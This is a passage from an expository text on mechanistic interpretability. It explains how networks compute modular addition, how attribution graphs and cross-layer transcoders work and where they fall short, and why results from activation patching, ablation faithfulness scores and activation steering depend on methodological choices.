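The same steps work by hand for modulus 7, with a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4°.

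cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434

cos(6w) = 0.623, sin(6w) = −0.782

cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.223

sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975

For the candidate c = 2, step 3 gives (−0.223)(−0.223) + (0.975)(0.975) = 1. The other candidates all score less:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
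| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so these scores cancel when the frequencies are added, and the margin grows to 3.5. For modulus 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score within 0.002 of the correct one. The trained network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would score about −2.

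### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies, to their network's embedding matrix. The matrix needed only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. As the inputs change, the weights of one attention head rise and fall at frequency k = 35, and one neuron's activation does so at k = 42. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It shows which quantities to look at, but a network could represent numbers as points on circles and then combine them by some other method.

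The output weights give more direct evidence. Multiplying the matrices after the MLP neurons gives a single matrix that maps 512 neuron activations to 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues approximated this matrix using only cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five frequencies, leaving a residual with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the activations along those directions should follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these functions account for 93% to 98% of the variance. The weights establish an operation that the network applies to every input, and the activations confirm that the quantities it needs are present. A formula with five fitted coefficients also accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

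For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the variance. The outgoing weights of the 44 neurons tuned to k = 14 also contain almost only the k = 14 frequency, so the network handles the frequencies largely in parallel.

Ablations test whether the network depends on these frequencies and directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss (the network's prediction error) significantly, while removing any other frequency does not raise it. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halves the loss. Removing only those ten directions raises it to 5.27, above the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

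In one of these experiments, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 well-fitted neurons with values calculated from their formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Unlike the ablations described earlier, this experiment tests a claim about what the neurons compute. Zeroing them could have shown at most that they matter. When the replacement kept only the terms required by the trigonometric identities, the loss fell by 77%. This supports the proposed algorithm, but it also shows that the formula is incomplete, because a complete description would also reproduce the network's errors.

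The explanation also helped in studying how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training, both with only the five frequencies present and with only those frequencies removed. The results suggest that the algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low during this period, so it gave almost no sign that the mechanism was forming. It rose only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

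The formulas describe 79 of the neurons poorly. For the rest, Nanda and colleagues fitted the products of sines and cosines to the activations rather than deriving them from the incoming weights, so step 2 is less well explained than step 3.

### The same answers from a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention weights fixed at a constant value. Fixing the weights removes the easiest way to multiply two inputs. Both networks answered every pair correctly, and both placed the numbers on circles, but they used different algorithms. The network with normal attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and the other used one they call the Pizza.

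The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily. The resulting logits are

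|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock formula with an extra factor that depends on a − b. For modulus 7, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both equal 2. The points for 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint for 4 and 5 is on the same line through the centre, but 0.90 away from it. At a single frequency, the Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for both pairs. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.22 for 3 + 6 and 0.90 for 4 + 5.

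Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They measured how much the correct logit still varies among pairs with the same a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. They also compared the effects of small changes to a's and b's embeddings, which should be the same in the Pizza algorithm because the network averages the two embeddings. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with normal attention.

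They then restricted the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. Under this restriction, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza algorithm might well have taken 75% as partial support for the Clock.

The two networks have the same behaviour only if "behaviour" means the answer with the highest logit, since anyone who records all the logits can find the pattern in a − b. But a researcher would have little reason to look for it without a specific alternative in mind.

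Neither algorithm is inevitable. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention they kept, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a threshold that was higher in wider networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% in networks with two to four layers. Most networks therefore reached full accuracy in some other way, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

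Later papers dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes both to a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, though they differ in detail. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped all the neurons that take part in each representation, compared hundreds of circuits, and concluded that networks with constant and with learned attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. Part of this dispute is about how much detail an algorithm's description should include, and Franklin-Hall thinks mechanists have no rule for deciding that. But a unified account must still explain why the correct logit depends strongly on a − b in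 one network and much less in the other.

The choice of mathematical tools can also hide a mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seem to use all frequencies at once because researchers analyzed them with a Fourier transform suited to addition. Those researchers had concluded that the networks multiply by a messier method than they use to add. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁴, which is 4. In a transform based on these powers, the embeddings contain only a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clear groups.

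### Attribution graphs

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work on a network that performs a single task. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use larger circuits, and more of them. The neurons in larger models are also harder to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for such models. The methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, describes how to build a replacement model, in which a part called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP layers. The transcoder consists of a large number of features. A feature is a learned unit that is inactive on most inputs, and people can often say what it responds to. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If f_j holds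 the activations of the features that read layer j, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{j→ℓ} f_j, summed over all layers j up to ℓ

where the matrix D_{j→ℓ} sets what those features write to layer ℓ. Training adjusts the features so that ŷ_ℓ comes close to the real MLP output while few features are active at once.

The researchers then run the original model on one prompt and draw a graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. Each edge records how much one node contributes directly to another. The researchers keep the nodes that matter most, manually group features with similar roles, and test the simplified graph by changing features in the original model.

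*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For a prompt asking for 36 + 59, the graph showed two main pathways in parallel. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other dealt only with the last digits, and included features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and that promote answers ending in 5. The model combined the two results near the output. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the last digit together leave only 95.

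When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph contains no such sequence. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition separately, by predicting the right answers. This makes the model's account poor evidence about how it added these two numbers, though good evidence about how people describe addition. The graph could be missing a step that resembles carrying, so it does not rule one out, but it does show routes to the answer that the model's account leaves out.

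### What the replacement model leaves out

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions of the replacement model. The full version replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate. According to Barez and colleagues, its most likely next token matches the original model's on about half of prompts. The local version, which researchers use to draw the graph for a particular prompt, adds back the difference between each estimate and the real MLP output. The graph shows these differences as "error nodes".

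*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the local version reproduces the original model exactly on its prompt because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The exact match is therefore not evidence for the graph. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph still gives the right output but explains very little.

The local version also copies the original model's attention weights and treats them as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended there. For "ABABA", the graph would not explain how an induction head finds the token after an earlier "A", which is the important step.

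Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's short summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reports that each circuit takes a few hours of work to understand, even for prompts of tens of words. The published examples, including the addition example, come from the successful quarter, and the computations the method can untangle may not resemble those it cannot.

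### Later improvements and disputes

The method has become much easier to use. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping and labelling of features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs, but the library still holds attention fixed, and training still takes a lot of compute. The paper also reports unstable results from training a transcoder directly on how well it replaces the original model. The transcoders are therefore still trained to minimise the error in the MLP outputs, which is only a proxy for how well they replace the model.

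Some researchers now state in advance what would refute a claim based on these graphs. In 2026 Michael Hanna and Ameisen asked whether language models plan rhymes, and set two conditions for counting something as planning. A feature for the rhyming word has to be active before the model writes the word, which rules out features that act only at the last moment. The feature also has to affect whether the model writes the word, since its early activity could otherwise be a by-product.

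A more basic objection is that the transcoder may produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this on a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. A simple case shows why training can reward this. If a model's first layer computes p from the input and its second layer computes q from p, a faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for p and one for q. But a first-layer feature can write to both layers, so one feature can produce both p and q. Training favours this shortcut because it uses fewer active features. The resulting graph has the right output but shows q coming straight from the input. Someone who relied on it would expect q to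 remain when p is removed, but in the real model q would disappear.

The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and transcoders that write to a single layer sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A convincing graph made with one kind of transcoder therefore needs a separate check, although the conflict doesn't show which circuit is right.

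*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that common measures of a graph's quality can miss a failure of this sort. The paper edits a model's weights to change one fact, then draws graphs with a transcoder trained before the edit. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from prompt to output travels entirely through features. On prompts about the edited fact, it fell by about 0.3. The completeness score, which also gives credit for partly explained paths, fell by only about 0.06, so on its own it would have given little sign that the transcoder no longer fitted the model where it had changed. On prompts about related but unedited facts, neither score changed much.

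### What a mechanism adds to an effect

Suppose a researcher knows only that zeroing an MLP layer makes a network fail at addition. The accounts in this section supply four further things:

- Parts, such as the ten directions in the neurons' activations, or a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. These are present when nobody intervenes.
- Operations. "Computes cos(w(a+b))" can be checked against the activations on every pair of inputs, whereas "processes the numbers" is one of Craver's filler terms.
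- Organisation. The Clock and the Pizza both start with numbers on circles and end with a logit for each answer, and they differ in how they combine the numbers in between.
- Predictions for changes nobody has tried. The Pizza formula implies that a network left with a single circle should fail when a and b are nearly opposite each other on it. When Zhong and colleagues made that change, accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b.

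## What an intervention effect measures

Few studies of language models follow a computation as far as Nanda and colleagues followed modular addition. Many rest on a measured effect, such as a fall in the logit difference after an ablation. Written out in full, an intervention effect is

effect = average over prompts x in D of [ m(M(x | do(h := h′))) − m(M(x)) ]

M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, D is the set of prompts, and m is the metric that turns an output into a number. The notation do(h := h′), from causal inference, means that the researcher sets the activation h to h′ and lets the rest of the run proceed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. The estimand here changes whenever h′, m or D changes.

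In the toy sentiment model, zero ablation of the head has an effect of −4 on the "loved" prompt, but on the "hated" prompt it raises the logit difference from −2 to 0, an effect of +2. If D holds two "hated" prompts for every "loved" one, the average effect is (−4 + 2 + 2)/3 = 0, even though without the head the model cannot choose between the two words on any of these prompts. If we instead measure the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, the effects are −4, −2 and −2, and the average is about −2.7.

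### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have studied these choices most closely on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use such signals to suppress the repeated name. At the last token, name-mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now usually "Mary".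 Two negative name-mover heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues report that their tests supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

Zhang and Nanda looked for these heads again with several versions of activation patching. To make the corrupted prompt, they either swapped the second "John" for "Mary" or added random noise to that token's embedding. They restored one head at a time from the clean run and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they used the probability of the right name as the metric, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads with the swap, but no name movers and only two S-inhibition heads with noise.

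The choice of which token to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three name mover heads. They attribute this to each corruption removing different information, so that restoring a head tests whether it carries that information. A head that matters for the task can score close to zero if the two prompts do not differ in the information it carries.

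A metric can miss a component, as probability did with one negative name mover. In the swapped prompts, the average probability of the original right answer was only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The detection cut-off was −0.027, and this head scored −0.022, so it went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor and did detect the head. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components.

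Zhang and Nanda found a similar disagreement about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Earlier research corrupted the prompts with noise and found that restoring MLP layers had the largest effect in the early-middle layers. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the effect at the peak was two to five times larger with noise than with swapped names, and swapping names produced no clear peak at that layer. They do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion. Swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

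### The 87% score

To test a whole circuit, a researcher can ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues divided the average logit difference of the ablated model by that of the full model and got 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes to the procedure.

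| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the receiver first |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
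| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest match to their claim. This method gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. An online summary of the paper, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, adds that averaging over only about four prompts reproduces the original 87%. It suggests this happens because an average over so few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

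The last row of the table concerns only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce a very large percentage, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The percentages for the middle half of the prompts also spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

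Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement, because different replacement values test different tasks. Replacing an activation with an average, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes whatever varies between the prompts and keeps whatever they share. Zero ablation removes both. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the fraction of the characters so far that are "x". One connection matters only because it carries the position of each character to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so a replacement from another prompt preserves this information and the connection seems unimportant. The same connection is essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

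Other researchers had used this program to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and all three seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. The methods replaced activations with values from other prompts, but the answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key based on the same kind of replacement as the methods, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Researchers also have to choose an ablation for the indirect-object task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if researchers only want to know how the model picks between names.

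### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself answer questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability.

Association describes what occurs together when nobody intervenes. In one example, a linear probe uses the activations at layer 12 to predict whether a text is positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not the claim that the model computes it there or uses it.

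An intervention effect is what happens when a researcher changes part of a model. Suppose zeroing the toy head lowers the correct answer's lead by 3 on average over equal numbers of "loved" and "hated" reviews. The researcher then knows the ablation's average effect on these reviews, but not yet whether the head is the only route from the review to the answer, or whether the effect would be the same on untested reviews.

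A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. For example, the toy model favoured "wonderful" on the "loved" prompt, and we can ask whether it would still have done so if the head had written −2 instead of 3. Pearl's method is to infer any unobserved factors from what happened, change the variable in question, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. The toy model has no unobserved factors, and the calculation gives a logit difference of −2, so it would have favoured "awful". An average effect can't answer the question because it combines effects from different prompts. The average of 0 computed earlier combined a drop of 4 on one prompt with a rise of 2 on each of the others.

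Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are therefore interventional claims worded as counterfactual ones. This seems too strict when the claim is about an activation. The weights specify how each activation depends on earlier ones, and once the prompt is fixed, only the choice of the next token is random. Running the same prompt again with one activation changed therefore answers the counterfactual question for that prompt. The objection is stronger for claims about sentiment itself. Nobody has equations for how a large model's "judgement" of a review depends on everything else, and an activation that carries sentiment may also carry the topic. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching in a transformer gives the same answer as counterfactual reasoning.

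### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. One network outputs max(A, B), so it needs only one of them to output 1, while another outputs min(A, B), so it needs both. An MLP layer can help compute either function, since max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A) and min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

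| Run | A | B | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A: corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noising A: clean run with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Denoising tests whether A is sufficient to restore the output while everything else stays corrupted, and noising tests whether A is necessary for the output while everything else stays clean. In the max network, restoring A fully restores the output, but corrupting A has no effect on the output because B still outputs 1. In the min network, restoring A has no effect on the output, but corrupting A fully corrupts it.

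A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither component matters in the max network, and one who used only denoising would conclude the same about the min network. The researcher who used only denoising might also restore A in the max network, call it "the mechanism", and never look for B. Joshi and colleagues consider this last mistake typical and endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions.

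Both results depend on the state of the rest of the network. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping names, restoring the S-inhibition heads was sufficient to recover the model's full preference for the right name, with a normalised logit difference of 1.04. When they corrupted prompts with noise, restoring the same heads was not sufficient, and the normalised logit difference reached only 0.49.

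Redundancy also makes it harder to define a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs the task as well as the full model, the model fails without it, and it contains nothing redundant. Lan and colleagues express the last of these as a condition on every component k in circuit C:

F(M, C without k) > F(M, C)

where F can be read as the mismatch between the circuit's behaviour and that of the model M.

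In the min network, the circuit {A, B} has all three properties, but no circuit in the max network does. There, {A} performs the task and contains nothing redundant, but the network still works without it. {A, B} performs the task, and the network fails without it, but either component could be dropped. A list of "the" components that perform a task may therefore have to omit a working component or include a dispensable one.

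Intervening on A and B together would distinguish the two networks. Denoising them separately gives effects that add up to 2 in the max network and 0 in the min network, while denoising both at once gives 1 in either. Zhang and Nanda made this kind of comparison for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if the layers depend on each other, like A and B in the min network. They point out that restoring several layers together also stops corrupted information from passing between them, which could also explain the higher peak.

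Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Backup components

Real models also have parts that can take over for one another. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but start copying the right name when the name movers are ablated. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later one compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that such self-repair also follows the ablation of single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcompensated.

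Self-repair makes an ablation effect smaller than the component's own contribution. Suppose a head adds c to the logit difference in the unmodified run, and when we ablate it, later components make up for a fraction r of the loss. The logit difference then changes by −(1 − r)c. If c is 2 and r is 0.7, the measured effect is −0.6.

The ablation measures how well the model does without the head, so it can understate how much the unmodified model relies on it. A backup head differs from component B in the max network because B outputs 1 whether or not anyone intervenes. A researcher who recorded only the unmodified run would see that B is active but might miss the backup head.

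Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has two causes, each enough to produce it alone. If two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it, the window would still have broken if only one had hit it. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability researchers inherit this problem when they define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

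An ablation can also have a large, specific effect that suggests the wrong function. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so the researchers could compare their results with the right answer. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

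Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the others sometimes stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. The chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who got such a result from a brain might call these "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game may need an operation that the others can do without. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but they did not show what any transistor did. With a different set of games, different transistors would have seemed specific to one game.

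### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the method and the wording of each on Pearl's ladder. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. In 76 of these the gap was one rung, typically because a paper used activation patching and then wrote about "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two rungs, as when a paper trains a probe and says the model "encodes" something.

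Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of ratings with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims from fixed instructions. Agreement among the seven, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The wording score fell short of the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The seven models differed in how many claims they rated as having a gap, from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42% the second time. The models probably share training data, including papers in this field, so Joshi and colleagues treat their agreement as a check on consistency, not accuracy.

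The coding rules also raise the figure. A hedged claim such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that there is only one, even where it may only have meant the circuit the researchers found. Reclassifying 12 claims that depended on such conventions lowered the rate to 47.0%. The rules are also not fully consistent. The rating instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. They present the study as a pilot that measures how readers could take the wording, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

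In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Backup heads violate the second assumption. Lin and Liu follow the practice in economics, where authors are expected to say why their data support a causal conclusion so that others can challenge the reasons.

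Lin and Liu began with ten deliberately selected papers, which one person coded. None had a section on the assumptions that its causal claims need, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, without clearly separating it from those assumptions. Lin and Liu say that the sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is.

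Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They again found no dedicated sections on assumptions in any of them, and they judged that either 19 or 26 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 for that judgement and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed even a clear statement in the body of a paper. The absence of dedicated sections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because abstracts rarely mention such sections.

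## Steering a behaviour and changing a variable the model uses

When researchers write that a direction in a model's activations "represents" something, they may mean that a probe can read it, that it is steerable (adding it changes the model's behaviour), or that the unmodified model depends on it, so that removing what is already present changes the behaviour. A mechanistic explanation needs the third property, natural dependence.

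Each of these can hold without the next. Suppose the toy sentiment model's residual stream has a third entry, z. The head writes 1 to z on the "loved" prompt and 0 on the "hated" one, and a spare neuron in the MLP layer adds max(0, z − 2) to the logit of "wonderful". A probe on z classifies both reviews correctly. Setting z to zero does not change the output on either prompt, because the neuron outputs zero whether z is 0 or 1. But adding 8 to z on the "hated" prompt makes the neuron output 6, which raises the logit difference from −2 to 4. Steering along the first entry, which the model does use, gave the same result.

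| Entry of the residual stream | Readable? | Steerable? | Natural dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (film or restaurant) | Yes | No | No |
| Third (faint copy of the sentiment) | Yes | Yes | No |
| First (the head's sentiment score) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The size of the addition is a clue to whether steering has changed a variable the model uses. The two prompts differ by only 1 in the third entry, and adding 1 there would have had no effect. In the first entry, adding the difference between the prompts is enough to change the answer.

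### Editing a state that the model keeps track of

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which a real change of state has one correct consequence, which they know in advance. A model reads a series of moves and keeps track of the state they lead to. In one version of the task, the eight states behave like quaternions, a number system in which ij = k but ji = −k. The states are 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or a minus sign, and every move multiplies the current state from the left. (The model itself sees arbitrary letters.)

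Starting from 1, the move i followed by the move j gives j·i = −k, while the opposite order gives i·j = k. The letter depends only on which moves have occurred, but the sign also depends on their order, so a model has to follow the sequence to get the sign right.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 28 layers, to write down the state after every move before giving the final answer. They then gave it a correct record up to some point and changed the activation at the last sign, in layer 12, without changing the text. If μ(s) is the average activation in state s, and s̃ is the state with the same letter and the opposite sign, the edit is

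h ← h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the change that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues chose this subspace from the differences between the average activations for the two signs. The whole residual stream has 3,584 dimensions.

Suppose the record has reached −k, and the edit turns this into +k inside the model. The quaternion rules give the correct next state in each case:

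| Next move | From −k, the written state | From +k, the edited state |
|---|---|---|
| i | +j | −j |
| j | −i | +i |

The model's next sign was the one implied by the edited state on 80% of the test prompts, and on 91% in a second version of the task with a different multiplication rule. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces, or in the dimensions outside the chosen subspace, scored about 2%. These control scores are far below 50% because, when an edit has no effect, the model continues correctly from the written state, which always implies the opposite sign.

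The table also shows how to tell whether an edit changed the model's state or only pushed it towards a particular answer. An edit that only pushed the model towards writing a minus sign would produce the right sign after the move i and the wrong one after the move j. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move, using prompts where the swap should reverse the sign. The model wrote the sign that fitted the actual move on about 79% of prompts in the quaternion version and 84% in the other version.

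They also tested whether an activation could carry an answer along with the state by pasting in an activation from another record, where the same state came before a different move. The model followed the current move on 80% of prompts in the quaternion version and 90% in the other version. On the remaining prompts, it copied the continuation from the record that supplied the activation.

The results were less consistent when the model wrote its own record. The edit then determined the next sign on 66% of prompts in the quaternion version, below the 70% threshold for success that Shih and colleagues had set, and on 90% in the other version. Both figures cover only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, which were 46% of the quaternion runs and 77% of the others. The final answer also followed the edited state on 72% and 85% of these runs. Another model, Mistral-7B, scored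 93% and 94% on the basic test when given a correct record.

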